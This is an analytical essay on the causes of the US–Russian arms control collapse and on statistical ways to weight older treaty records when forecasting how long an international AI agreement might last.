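According to *A Hybrid Matryoshka and a Monastery* (Bogdanov, 2021), experts broadly agree on what caused the crisis but stress different parts of it. *Hard Times for Arms Control* (Miller, 2022) gives a typical list of causes: worsening relations among the great powers, the rise of China, new weapons, cheating, and the strength of arms control's opponents in the United States. Miller suggests that the turn against arms control came in 1999, when the US Senate rejected the test ban treaty.

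The table sets these causes against the five main endings. The entries are judgments based on the treaties' histories, and some are debatable.

| Ending | Russian violations | US politics | Other powers | New technology | Breakdown in relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM: US exit, 2002 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| CFE: Russian suspension, 2007, and exit, 2023 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
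| INF: US exit, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Open Skies: US exit, 2020 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| New START: Russian suspension, 2023, and no successor, 2026 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |

No cause appears in every row. New technology contributed to four of the endings but probably decided none of them.

Explanations are easy to produce after the event, so a warning given beforehand deserves more weight. Arbatov (2015), a Russian scholar who took part in the START negotiations, wrote that political and technological change was eroding the treaties and that they might soon collapse. Most of them later did. But pessimism about arms control is common enough to be right occasionally. Thomas Schelling, a founder of arms control theory, complained in the winter of 1985 that arms control had gone wrong, and two years later the United States and the Soviet Union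 signed the INF Treaty.

A cause of the collapse justifies giving older cases less weight in forecasts about other agreements if the cause has strengthened since the Cold War, acts on parties other than the United States and Russia, and is likely to last as long as the agreement in question. The cause must have strengthened because one that was as strong in 1975 as it is today already affected the older cases, so it gives no reason to discount them.

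### Russian violations

Christopher Ford, a senior State Department official in the first Trump administration, blames Moscow. His remarks prepared for members of Congress, *Leveraging Strength into Peace* (2024), list Russian breaches of the INF, CFE and Open Skies treaties and of the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, along with broken promises to withdraw short-range nuclear weapons and to respect Ukraine's borders. Brooks, the chief American negotiator of START I, is friendlier to arms control but takes a similar view in *The End of Arms Control?* (2020). He writes that Russian cheating "has poisoned the political well" and that Washington could reasonably expect Russia to violate New START too if the treaty became inconvenient.

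Russia met New START's limits on time in 2018, and Brooks reported in 2020 that the treaty was working smoothly, so Ford overstates his case when he says that Putin "has literally kept none of his legally-binding obligations". Violations also don't explain the first exit, the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, which Ford himself attributes to the missile programmes of third countries, above all North Korea.

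Some of the fiercest critics of Russian conduct also give a reason to doubt that it explains the change after 2000. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a study of a century of agreements, Dodge (2026) argues that adversaries have ignored treaties whenever they were inconvenient, while the United States kept to the letter of them. The National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank sceptical of arms control, published the study in August 2026. Dodge uses cases going back to the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s to illustrate American mistakes, so they can't show how often states cheat, but they do suggest that states were cheating long before 2000.

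In that case, it was the American response that changed. Keith Payne, the institute's co-founder, writes in the foreword that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations and that this reluctance may prolong an agreement. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty throughout the Krasnoyarsk dispute, and it stayed in the INF Treaty for more than four years after formally accusing Russia of breaking it. A violation gave it grounds to leave, but the timing depended on who was in office. The Cold War record also looks less reassuring as a result, since some treaties may have survived then only because the United States tolerated breaches.

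Whether a violation leads to an exit also depends on the kind of agreement. *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) distinguishes agreements that work like contracts between rivals from agreements that set a norm for everyone. It is rational to leave a contract that the other side has substantially broken. But a state that left the Chemical Weapons Convention because another had used nerve gas would usually weaken the ban without gaining anything it wanted. The United States has for years accused Russia of violating that convention and remains a party.

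A deal in which two rivals each limited their AI development would resemble a contract, so a serious breach could easily end it. A worldwide ban on a particular use of AI might survive breaches much better. Cheating isn't new and is likely to remain a danger as long as there are rivals, so a forecaster should keep the Cold War cases and look at how often parties violated treaties as well as how often they withdrew.

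### American politics

Republican administrations made three of the four formal exits. Krepon (2021), a historian of arms control and co-founder of the Stimson Center, describes the American right's ideological objection that agreements confine US nuclear capabilities and are a poor substitute for freedom of action. Miller quotes Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official under George W. Bush, who wrote that he and like-minded colleagues were engaged in "arms control control".

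Republican presidents' record on arms control with Moscow has changed since the Cold War. They signed SALT I and the ABM, INF, CFE, START I and Open Skies treaties, but since START I in 1991 none has signed a verifiable nuclear arms treaty with Moscow that took effect.

Analysts disagree about how much the Bush administration needed to leave the ABM Treaty. Miller and Arbatov, in *Mad Momentum Redux?*, point out that eighteen years later the United States had only 44 long-range interceptors and planned to have 64, while the treaty allowed 100. They conclude that "light amendments" would have been enough to save it. Brooks agrees that the number was within the limit, but notes that the interceptors defend the whole country. The treaty's main purpose was to prevent a nationwide defence, so an amendment allowing one would not have been light, and Russia had already rejected the Clinton administration's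 request for such an amendment. Still, the small size of the force suggests that the administration objected to the limits themselves at least as much as it needed to exceed them.

American politics can't explain why Russia suspended CFE or New START. Biden chose not to return to Open Skies, so a change of president didn't undo the damage either. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association puts much of the blame for New START's lapse on Trump personally, writing that he "squandered numerous opportunities" for talks and that presidents since Kennedy had done better. If he is right, a different president might have kept some limits in place, though Moscow would still have had to agree to inspections.

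This cause has the clearest record of affecting agreements with other partners and on other subjects. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after three years, and Trump withdrew the American signature from the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers conventional weapons. Brooks thinks Russians may doubt that any American agreement will outlast the administration that made it, and other governments could have the same doubt. In *No Losers*, Perkovich suggests that the nuclear arms control regime may be beyond repair, partly because domestic politics punish compromise.

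The cause is reversible in principle, because an election can bring in a friendlier government. But a president can withdraw from an agreement without anyone else's approval, while a new treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so even an occasional hostile government is dangerous. If each presidential term had an 80% chance of a government willing to stay, an agreement would have about a one-in-three chance of lasting five terms (0.8⁵). Forecasters should therefore give Cold War cases somewhat less weight when the agreement includes the United States. An agreement between China and the European Union would not have this problem, though it might have similar ones.

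### More than two powers

Cold War arms control relied on a rough balance between two countries that owned nearly all the nuclear weapons. Miller argues that such a balance is no longer enough. A change in Chinese forces now affects American and Indian plans, and a change in Indian forces affects Pakistan's. Ford cites a Pentagon forecast that China will have about 1,500 warheads by 2035, close to the number New START allowed each party to deploy.

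Other countries' weapons played a part in ending three of the agreements. North Korea's weapons contributed to the end of the ABM Treaty, and China's contributed to the end of the INF Treaty and New START.

Arbatov has long resisted the conclusion that two-party limits are out of date. In *A New Era of Arms Control* (2019), he argued that only continued nuclear arms control can create the conditions for a gradual move to talks among more countries. He and Miller describe the prospect of a many-sided nuclear world as "a convenient argument" for abandoning treaties. That is a fair point about New START, since the United States and Russia still held about 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons in 2020. It is weaker for the INF Treaty, because China had built up missiles of the kind the treaty banned.

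Choi (2021), in *The Post-Power Shift Effectiveness of International Security Institutions*, argues more generally that rules reflect the balance of power at the time states write them, and that a great power that has grown stronger will demand new rules or flout the old ones. Choi therefore expects that, after a large shift in power, agreements that bind several great powers will do badly and agreements that mainly bind weaker states will last. The Concert of Europe, a nineteenth-century arrangement among the great powers to manage their disputes, broke down in the Crimean War. The Nonproliferation Treaty, which mostly stops other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, survived the end of the Cold War.

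The theory doesn't fit the 1990s well. The collapse of the Soviet Union was among the largest power shifts of the century, yet the ABM, INF and START I treaties all survived it. It may be that the effect was slow and that by 2001 Russia had become too weak to punish the United States for leaving the ABM Treaty, but a theory that allows a ten-year delay is hard to test on so few cases. Choi also measures whether members cooperate and avoid war with one another, which isn't the same as whether an agreement survives.

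For AI, Choi's argument implies that limits on the leading powers would be fragile if one of them pulled ahead, and that joint efforts to keep dangerous systems from everyone else would be sturdier. China's rise is unlikely to reverse soon, but whether it justifies giving older treaties less weight depends on who joins the new agreement. The INF Treaty was weak because a major missile power remained outside it. This is a cohort effect, and an agreement that included China from the start would not have that weakness. New outsiders could still emerge, especially where a capability spreads quickly.

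### Technology that outgrew the texts

Treaties define weapons in fixed terms, but weapons technology keeps changing. Miller and Arbatov describe several distinctions that have blurred as a result. The same cruise missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the target may not know which until it lands. Accurate conventional weapons can now threaten radars, submarines in port and other parts of a nuclear force. Some missile defence interceptors can also destroy satellites.

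This is almost purely an age effect, because a treaty's text starts to fall behind technology as soon as the treaty is signed. SALT I was badly out of date in less than ten years. It froze the number of missile launchers but didn't limit the warheads on each missile. The United States had begun deploying missiles with several warheads in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed. By the end of the decade, Americans feared that these Soviet missiles could destroy their own in the silos, and that fear helped turn opinion against SALT II.

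Governments can update a treaty if they want to. Miller and Arbatov propose a successor to New START that would count hypersonic weapons, long-range underwater drones and the weapons actually loaded on bombers under one ceiling, and they think inspectors could check most of the new systems with existing methods. They leave cyber weapons, space weapons and drones with artificial intelligence for later. Miller doubts that a verifiable agreement could ever limit cyber capabilities, and he also expects negotiators to find artificial intelligence hard to constrain.

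Technological change would probably be a worse problem for an AI agreement than it was for missile treaties. Brookings' *Arms control needs a shot in the arm* notes that technology with both civilian and military uses increasingly comes from private companies and spreads to more actors. A missile design can stay in service for decades, but a definition of an advanced AI system may be obsolete within a few years. Old treaties are still informative, but their lifespans may need rescaling. If a treaty becomes outdated after a certain number of product generations, thirty years of missile development could correspond to a much shorter period in AI. Negotiators could slow this by letting a technical body revise definitions without reopening the whole agreement.

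### The quarrel over NATO and Ukraine

When Russia suspended CFE in 2007 and New START in 2023, it mostly cited other disputes, first NATO's expansion and then American support for Ukraine. Miller and Arbatov call the sharp turn in world politics after 2012 an "especially devastating blow" to nuclear arms control. Brooks adds that some Russian leaders, probably including Putin, believe the United States wants to change their government, while many Americans believe Russia is trying to undermine their elections.

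Ford turns this into a theory with a scale of trust. At one end are friends such as the United States and Britain, who need no arms control. In the middle are rivals who worry about each other but can still make deals. At the other end are enemies too hostile to trust any agreement. He thinks the United States and Russia were near the friendly end in 2002 and have since moved so far toward the hostile end that arms control may no longer be possible between them. On his scale, a treaty can fail because trust is high or because it is low. The ABM Treaty ended when many Americans thought they no longer needed it, and New START lost its inspections when the two governments could barely talk. Because the theory allows for both explanations, it risks fitting any outcome.

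The idea that poor relations end arms control also fits some historical cases badly. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I and the ABM Treaty in 1972, soon after the United States had mined Haiphong harbour in North Vietnam and damaged Soviet ships. New START inspections continued for six years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, until the pandemic. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that rivals don't need trust as long as each believes the other benefits from cooperating. Its example is the Vienna Document, a set of European rules for exchanging military information, which it says endured when relations worsened. But by 2020 the United States had formally found that Russia wasn't following those rules, so they endured only in part.

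Bad relations seem to end agreements when governments stop keeping arms control separate from their other disputes. That separation broke down between the United States and Russia in 2022 and 2023 over the war in Ukraine. A forecaster can learn rather little from this about, for example, India and Pakistan. But it suggests that a crisis over Taiwan could end an unrelated AI agreement between the United States and China, however old the agreement was and however well the parties were complying.

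Trachtenberg (2025) argues more generally in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that no meaningful agreement is possible while Russia and China both want to overturn the existing world order. The Soviet Union had similar ambitions, but it still destroyed its intermediate-range missiles under the INF Treaty. Trachtenberg regards Soviet arms control as a search for one-sided advantage, and some of it was, but the treaties still imposed real limits.

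Relations can also improve quickly. The Soviet Union walked out of the Geneva missile talks in 1983 and signed the INF Treaty four years later, after a change of leader. The *Expert Survey* from Johnson's Russia List asked whether nuclear arms control was dead. Arbatov answered that bilateral arms control was nearing its end, while Krepon answered "No, or not necessarily". But friendlier words between presidents are not enough. Trump and Putin both expressed interest in nuclear talks before New START expired, but the Deep Cuts Commission's *After the New START treaty* identified the war, the modernisation of arsenals and verification as obstacles, and all three remain.

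### Forgetting and contagion

Miller and Arbatov blame people more than circumstances. They see the core of the problem as a new generation of leaders who inherited arms control "for free" and have little idea of what the world was like without it. The same explanation would apply to any agreement whose founders eventually retire. But it doesn't fit the first exit well, when Bush left the ABM Treaty. Donald Rumsfeld, his defence secretary at the time, had already held that job in the 1970s. He had a considered objection to the treaty and can hardly have forgotten the Cold War.

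Arbatov has since changed his emphasis. In *Nuclear Disarmament as a Vanishing Scenery*, written after Trump's return to power, he attributed the disintegration to great-power tension, a changing world order and new weapons. Forecasters shouldn't be very confident in their ranking of the causes if such an experienced observer can change his within a few years.

The exits may also have encouraged one another. The clearest example is START II, which collapsed the day after the ABM Treaty ended. Miller argues that when agreements end early, governments come to see their benefits as unreliable and put less effort into new ones. This loss of confidence could spread to new partners, because a government considering an AI agreement with Washington can see how its earlier agreements ended.

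So far, broken agreements haven't stopped governments from signing new ones when they wanted limits. Russia signed the Moscow Treaty five months after the United States gave notice that it would leave the ABM Treaty, and it signed New START in 2010. The loss of confidence may instead affect the terms governments agree to. The Moscow Treaty was easier to leave than the ABM Treaty, and New START had an end date. If future agreements follow that pattern, forecasters will need to pay more attention to whether governments renew them and rely less on counts of withdrawals from treaties without end dates.

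## Do other international records change from one era to the next?

Other international records do change between eras, but they don't all worsen at the same time. Countries now leave international organisations about as often as they did decades ago. Allies seem to have kept fewer of their promises after 1945, in years when the US–Soviet treaties were holding. Many European arms agreements failed in the 1930s, and five European countries left the landmine treaty within a few months of one another in 2025 and 2026.

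The evidence that agreements of every kind have become more fragile since 2000 is weak. Better evidence suggests that failures come in waves, usually when relations among the major powers break down, and that each wave affects only some agreements.

### Withdrawals from international organisations

The longest count of exits covers formal organisations such as the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three or four a year, with no recent rise. The count draws mainly on news archives and covers 198 countries and 534 organisations, each with a founding treaty, a secretariat and at least three member states. Because the number of organisations has grown, the rate per membership has probably fallen. Von Borzyskowski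 and Vabulas extended the count to 2026 for Good Authority and still found no escalation over the past 10 to 15 years.

The withdrawals do cluster in certain periods. The Axis powers and some other European and Latin American countries left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization between 1935 and 1940. The Soviet Union and its neighbours left the WHO, UNESCO and other global bodies between 1949 and 1952. A smaller peak followed the Iranian revolution in 1979. There is no comparable peak after 2000, when the exits from the US–Russian treaties began.

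The two records measure different things, however. Countries withdrew from an organisation in only 2 percent of country-years. A typical country belongs to dozens of organisations, so the yearly chance that it leaves any particular one is probably below 0.1 percent. After 2000, the US–Russian treaties lost a party at a rate of 2.6 percent a year. Most organisations require little of their members and carry on when one leaves, whereas a two-party treaty ends with the first exit. The count of withdrawals also leaves out treaties without an organisation attached, such as New START, so it could stay flat while arms control collapsed.

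Exits from organisations are also easier to reverse. About half of the countries that withdrew later returned, and by some calculations governments carry out only about 10 percent of their threats to leave. In 2018, the first Trump administration announced it would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs for the United States and stayed. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas therefore see withdrawal mostly as a bargaining tool. This view fits the arms treaties poorly, because all four formal notices in the US–Russian count led to an exit and neither country has come back.

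The American exits of 2025 and 2026 may yet change this record. On 7 January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies. It had already left the WHO or was about to, and its departure from UNESCO takes effect on 31 December 2026. Only six of the 66 bodies are formal organisations by the scholars' definition, and a few, including the United Nations University, have no member states, so no government can leave them. The United States is staying in the UN, the World Bank and NATO. Still, leaving six formal organisations at once would be a sharp break, because the country had left only 18 in its history and never more than two in one year.

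It would be a break in American behaviour, though. The president who announced these exits also took the United States out of the INF and Open Skies treaties, and other governments haven't so far followed in large numbers. Governments sometimes follow a powerful member out. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left over the next five years. But they may have shared Britain's complaints, and most withdrawals in the data involve one country with one grievance.

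### The landmine treaty

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines came into force in 1999, and no member left for a quarter of a century. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice, and their exits took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. They made up about 3 percent of the treaty's roughly 165 members. In March 2025 Lithuania also became the first country to leave the treaty on cluster munitions.

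All five countries border Russia, which never joined the ban, and all five explained their decision by the threat from Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. They had belonged to the treaty for very different lengths of time, from about 13 years for Poland to more than 22 for Lithuania. Because they still left together, something about the period must have prompted them to leave. It is therefore easier here than with the US–Russian treaties to separate the effect of how long a country has been a member from the effect of the era.

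But the effect was narrow. Norway also borders Russia and stayed, as did nearly all the members that had no reason to fear a Russian invasion. Treating the five exits as a sign that treaties in general had weakened would overestimate the risk for most of the other 160 members. The narrower lesson, as with China and the INF Treaty, is that a limit becomes hard to keep when a dangerous rival isn't bound by it.

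Ukraine could not leave the same way because it was at war. Under the treaty, a country that is fighting when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the text has no suspension clause. Russia had done the same with CFE and New START. A strict exit clause may therefore change how a treaty fails more than how likely it is to fail.

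### European arms agreements since 1919

In a study of conventional arms control, Lippert lists agreements in Europe since the First World War and judges how each turned out. The study defines arms control broadly, to include peace treaties that disarmed the losers, demilitarised islands and ceasefire zones as well as negotiated limits between rivals. The table groups 37 agreements by the period in which governments made them and omits the 1999 update of CFE because it never came into force.

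| Period | Agreements | Still in effect | Complete failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919–1932 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| 1933–1939 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1940–1948 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1949–1986 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1987–1991 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1992–2001 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2002–2015 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **37** | **12** | **10** |

The agreements that are neither in effect nor failures include some that served their purpose and ended, some that events made irrelevant, and a few mixed cases. Lippert puts INF and CFE in this last group.

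Eight of the 17 interwar agreements failed completely, against two of the 20 made since 1940. If the ten failures were spread at random across the 37 agreements, at least eight would be interwar only about 1.5 percent of the time. That looks like stronger evidence of an era effect than anything in the US–Russian count, but the failures weren't independent, because German rearmament and the Second World War ended several agreements at once. The older agreements have also had longer to fail. The two later failures, the Soviet–Finnish peace of 1940 and the 2015 Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine, were both attempts to stop a war between Moscow or its allies and a neighbour.

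The judgments are also open to dispute. Lippert counts the 2008 ceasefire plan for Georgia as a success that is still in effect, although Georgia and the European Union maintain that Russia never pulled its troops back as the plan required. Lippert's appendix lists the 1947 demilitarisation of the Dodecanese islands as no longer valid, but the main table lists it as in effect.

What an agreement covers seems to matter at least as much as when it was made. The four interwar survivors all concern particular places: Svalbard, the Åland Islands, certain Aegean islands and the Turkish Straits. No interwar agreement that capped a major power's forces as a whole survives. Later periods show the same pattern less clearly. INF and CFE are gone, and the buffer zone in Cyprus has lasted since the Cold War, but the cap on German forces that came with reunification in 1990 also survives. An apparent difference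 between eras could therefore come from a change in the mix of agreements, for instance from islands to missiles.

The appendix labels each period by whether governments were optimistic about European security. Of the 37 agreements, 29 come from the optimistic periods, which make up only about a third of the years. This is partly circular, since peace treaties follow wars and agreements themselves encourage optimism. But if governments mostly sign when they are hopeful, the average agreement will later face worse conditions than it did at signing. A forecaster who judges a new agreement by the mood at its signing will tend to be too confident.

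### Is the interwar collapse a closer parallel than the Cold War?

The interwar agreements most like the ABM Treaty or New START are four naval treaties in which major powers bargained over numbers of their main weapons. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. Japan gave notice of termination in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later, on the earliest date its text allowed. The London treaty of 1930, which extended the limits to smaller ships, expired on the same day. Hitler renounced Germany's 1935 naval agreement with Britain in April 1939, and the second London treaty, signed in 1936, lapsed when war began that September.

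Those four treaties were in force for about 25 treaty-years and had two exits, a rate of about 8 percent a year. The US–Russian treaties have had the same rate since the start of 2020, but the match is partly luck, because two exits are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1 to 28 percent. If great-power arms limits failed often in the 1930s, rarely between 1972 and 1991, and often again in recent years, the quiet Cold War period may be the unusual one. The quiet could also be chance, because at 8 percent a year, a run of 30 treaty-years without an exit, like that of the Cold War treaties, would still happen about 9 percent of the time.

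The naval limits also collapsed in a similar way to the recent ones. They collapsed within about five years, and Japan, a rising power, played a large part. It had accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States, and later demanded equality. The naval treaties had five parties, which also makes them closer to today's problem of several nuclear powers than any Soviet–American agreement was.

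In other respects the Cold War is a better guide than the naval treaties. Germany and Japan left those treaties before starting wars of conquest, whereas the United States, the strongest military power, made three of the four recent withdrawals. Nuclear weapons now make a war between the major powers far more dangerous for whoever starts it. The naval treaties also had no inspections, unlike INF and New START. Lippert notes that the Washington treaty left each country to monitor the others by its own means.

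So the interwar record is probably the closer parallel for how limits among several powers break down, and the Cold War for how two wary rivals can maintain them. A forecaster who uses only one of the two is making a large assumption about the kind of world in which the new agreement will operate.

### Did allies keep fewer promises after 1945?

Alliances are easier to test than most treaties because a war shows whether governments keep their promises. In a 2018 study, Berkemeier and Fuhrmann checked whether states honoured their alliance commitments in wars from 1816 to 2003. According to a 2023 paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, they found that states honoured 66 percent of their commitments before the Second World War and 22 percent afterwards.

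*Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a critique from Norway's defence research institute, reports 59 tests of promises to defend an ally before 1945 and 43 from 1945 on. States kept 41 percent of these promises over the whole period and, by Storm's figures, 14 percent from 1945 on, or 6 of 43. These numbers imply that states kept about 36 of the 59 earlier promises, or 61 percent. A fall from 61 to 14 percent would be far too large to be due to chance if every test were independent.

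Several things besides declining honesty could explain it. Only wars count as tests, so an alliance that deters attackers never enters the data. Storm calculates that wars tested 53 percent of the defence alliances active before 1945 but only 19 percent of those active afterwards, even though the number of alliances had grown. The alliances that attackers challenged were probably the weaker ones. NATO doesn't appear at all. Its members invoked their mutual defence clause after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the data cover only wars between states.

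The definition of keeping a promise is also strict, since an ally must join the war and either commit at least 1,000 troops or suffer at least 100 battle deaths. By that standard, the United States broke its promise in all five of its cases after 1945. Two come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, both of which it had promised to defend. A third is the 1958 crisis over islands held by Taiwan. American warships escorted Taiwanese supply convoys and China stopped short of taking the islands, which many people would call keeping a promise. The text of the alliance was also vague, as was common after 1945, when the United States usually promised only to "act to meet the common danger" under its constitution.

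Estimates of alliance reliability depend a good deal on counting rules. Studies from the 1980s found that states honoured only about a quarter of alliances. Leeds and co-authors later looked at what each treaty required and found a rate of 74.5 percent for 1816 to 1944. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, put the figure at about two-thirds over two centuries. They also find lower reliability after 1945, particularly in alliances with many members, but trace the decline in those alliances to a small number of closely related cases. The INF and Open Skies exits pose the same problem for the arms control record because they are also closely related.

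Some of the decline may well be real. If so, it began around 1945, shortly before the record of great-power arms control improved. That counts against the idea that all international promises become stronger or weaker together as the general level of trust changes.

### Testing a model outside its own period

Counts of failures can't show whether the causes of failure have changed, so researchers fit a statistical model to one period and test how well it predicts another. Kaplow (2024) did this for the spread of nuclear weapons in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*. Most earlier research had assumed that the same factors led countries to seek the bomb in 1945 and in 2010.

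Kaplow's method uses a rolling window. In a hypothetical example, a researcher fits a model to the years 1950 to 1969, uses it to predict which countries sought nuclear weapons in every other period, then moves the window forward and repeats. The model's accuracy should be about the same in every other period if the causes of proliferation are stable, and should fall in years further from the window if they drift. Kaplow concludes that the causes did shift, and suggests three reasons to expect it: nuclear technology became easier to obtain, the strategic environment changed, and the Nonproliferation Treaty and its inspections came into being.

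Accuracy can fall even if the causes of proliferation stay the same. Few countries have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, so each window contains only a handful of cases, and a model fitted to so few will pick up coincidences that don't recur. The kinds of countries seeking the bomb also changed. The first to build it were major powers, while later seekers included Libya, Iraq and North Korea. The same causes could produce different patterns in such different countries.

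Political instability is more common, so it allows a better test. In 2010 Goldstone and co-authors published a well-known model that used a few facts about a country, chiefly its type of political system, to predict civil wars and collapses of government two years ahead with over 80 percent accuracy. Bowlsby and co-authors re-examined the model in *The Future Is a Moving Target* (2020) and found that its accuracy varied a great deal over time. Accuracy peaked in 1995–2004, the years the original team had used to validate the model, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings of 2011 broke out in the kind of autocracy that the model rated as stable, but they didn't account for the whole decline. Models of armed conflict and of nonviolent uprisings had similar trouble.

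The model's peak in the validation years may partly reflect selection. Researchers who try several models tend to publish one that did well on the test they set, so its performance would probably drop somewhat in later years even if the world hadn't changed. Treaty forecasters take a similar risk when they choose a break date after seeing the withdrawals. Still, a model that did well on years outside its training data did worse within about a decade, which is a reason to doubt that a pattern from the 1970s will hold in the 2030s.

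These tests show that patterns can become outdated, but they don't show that agreements have become less durable. A model can lose accuracy because events became rarer or began happening in different places. A forecaster also can't run a rolling window on the US–Russian treaties, because most windows would contain one exit or none.

Kaplow (2022) examined nuclear weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010 and found that members of the Nonproliferation Treaty were more likely to pursue the bomb when there had been more violations in the recent past. Kaplow argues that each government will comply only while it believes the others are complying, and that their recent behaviour is its best evidence. A common cause, such as regional tension, could also produce violations close together. But if Kaplow's explanation is right, recent cases deserve extra weight because governments themselves consider them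 when deciding whether to keep an agreement.

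## How can a forecaster give older cases less weight?

A forecaster who gives recent decades extra weight has to choose how much. An estimate from the whole record could be too low if the hazard was lower in earlier years than it is now. An estimate from recent decades alone could be far off by chance, because they contain so few treaty-years. Statisticians call the first problem bias and the second variance, and reducing one usually increases the other.

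### What dropping old data costs

When a structural break interrupts their data, economic forecasters can do better by keeping some of the older observations than by following the standard practice of discarding them all. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that this can be true even when the forecaster knows exactly when the break happened. Older observations pull the forecast toward an outdated value, but they also make it less variable. They help most when the break was small, when few observations have accumulated since, and when the old data were less noisy than the new.

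For the simplest task, estimating an average when the noise is the same before and after the break, their formula for the best share of old observations in the sample reduces to

1 / (2*n*δ²),

where *n* is the number of observations since the break and δ is the size of the shift, measured in standard deviations of the noise. With 25 new observations and a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, half of the sample should be old. With a shift of 0.5, the old share falls to 8 percent, or about two observations.

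Treaty exits are a good case for keeping old data, because a period with a low hazard also has little random variation in its number of exits. Suppose the true hazard was zero before 2000 and has been 2.6 percent a year since. An estimate from the 151 later treaty-years would typically miss the recent hazard by about 1.3 percentage points. An estimate from all 225 treaty-years would be 0.9 points too low on average, but it would vary less by chance, and its typical miss would be about 1.2 points. Including the older years would therefore slightly improve the estimate even if the two periods were that different. Dropping them would help only if the recent hazard were above roughly 3.4 percent a year.

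If the hazard was 1 percent a year before 2020 and has been 8.1 percent since, the typical error is 6.4 percentage points with all the data and 5.7 with only the data since 2020. Counting the older exits and treaty-years at a tenth of their weight lowers it to 4.5 points, so the older data are still useful even after an eightfold rise in the hazard.

These calculations assume that the forecaster knows how large the break was, which nobody does. Pesaran and Timmermann tested several methods on simulated data, with 5,000 runs for each kind of break, and compared them with a forecaster who ignored breaks. When a small break came three-quarters of the way through 100 observations, estimating its date and using only the later data cut the squared error by 14 percent. Averaging the forecasts from many starting dates, without looking for the break, cut it by 21 percent. When the break was twice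 as large, and so easier to find, estimating its date worked better, cutting the error by 60 percent, compared with 44 percent for averaging.

The method for calculating the best share of old data generally did slightly worse than dropping the old data. It needed estimates of the date and size of the break, and errors in those estimates made the calculated share unreliable. An earlier paper by the same two economists, *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, adds that the sample after a break is usually small, so formulas derived for large samples may be inaccurate. The treaty record since 2020 consists of 25 treaty-years and two exits, which is much less data than either paper was written for.

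### Turning a count of exits into a forecast

To compare ways of discounting, a forecaster needs one formula that works for any set of exits and treaty-years, including a set with no exits. If the hazard λ is constant within the data and exits are independent, the probability of seeing *d* exits in *T* treaty-years is proportional to

λᵈ exp(−λ*T*).

A Bayesian forecaster multiplies this by a prior, which describes which hazards seemed plausible before the forecaster saw the data. The Gamma(0.5, 0) distribution, a common prior for counts of rare events, has the same effect as adding half an exit and no treaty-years to the record. The result is a Gamma(*d* + 0.5, *T*) distribution for the hazard, with an average of (*d* + 0.5)/*T*.

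Averaging the survival probability exp(−λ*t*) over all the plausible values of λ gives

chance of surviving *t* more years = (*T* / (*T* + *t*))^(*d* + 0.5).

With all four formal exits and all 225 treaty-years, the chance of surviving ten more years is (225/235)^4.5, or 82 percent.

The half exit in the prior matters most when the data contain no exits. The years before 2000 alone give a forecast of (74/84)^0.5, or 94 percent, and the remaining 6 percent chance of an exit comes entirely from the prior. Adding a full exit instead of a half would lower the forecast to 88 percent. With the data since 2000, the same change lowers the forecast only from 75 to 73 percent.

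### A cut-off date

The crudest way to discount older cases is to give full weight to cases after a chosen date and none to earlier ones. The next table shows the formula's results for several cut-off dates, with the pre-2000 record for comparison.

| Data used | Exits | Treaty-years | Chance of lasting ten more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 only | 0 | 74 | 94% |
| All years | 4 | 225 | 82% |
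| Since 1992 | 4 | 195 | 80% |
| Since 2000 | 4 | 151 | 75% |
| Since 2010 | 3 | 84 | 68% |
| Since 2020 | 2 | 25 | 43% |

Discounting the Cold War changes the forecast little. Leaving out everything before the Soviet Union dissolved lowers it by 2 points, and leaving out the 1990s as well lowers it by another 5. Moving the start of the window from 2000 to 2020 lowers it by 32 points. No exits occurred before 2000, so including those years only adds 74 treaty-years to the 151 from 2000 onward. The exits are concentrated near the end of the record, so a shorter window keeps many of them while dropping most of the years without exits.

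Whether détente is relevant to the present therefore changes the forecast by only a few percentage points. It would be more useful to debate whether the conditions since 2020 are lasting or temporary.

Results from the short windows are also very unstable. The estimated ten-year survival chance is 37 percent with a 2019 start, 43 percent with a 2020 start and 54 percent with a 2021 start, because each later start drops one exit from the data. The 43 percent is an average, and the data since 2020 are compatible with anything from 7 to 85 percent. The data since 2000 narrow that range to between 53 and 91 percent.

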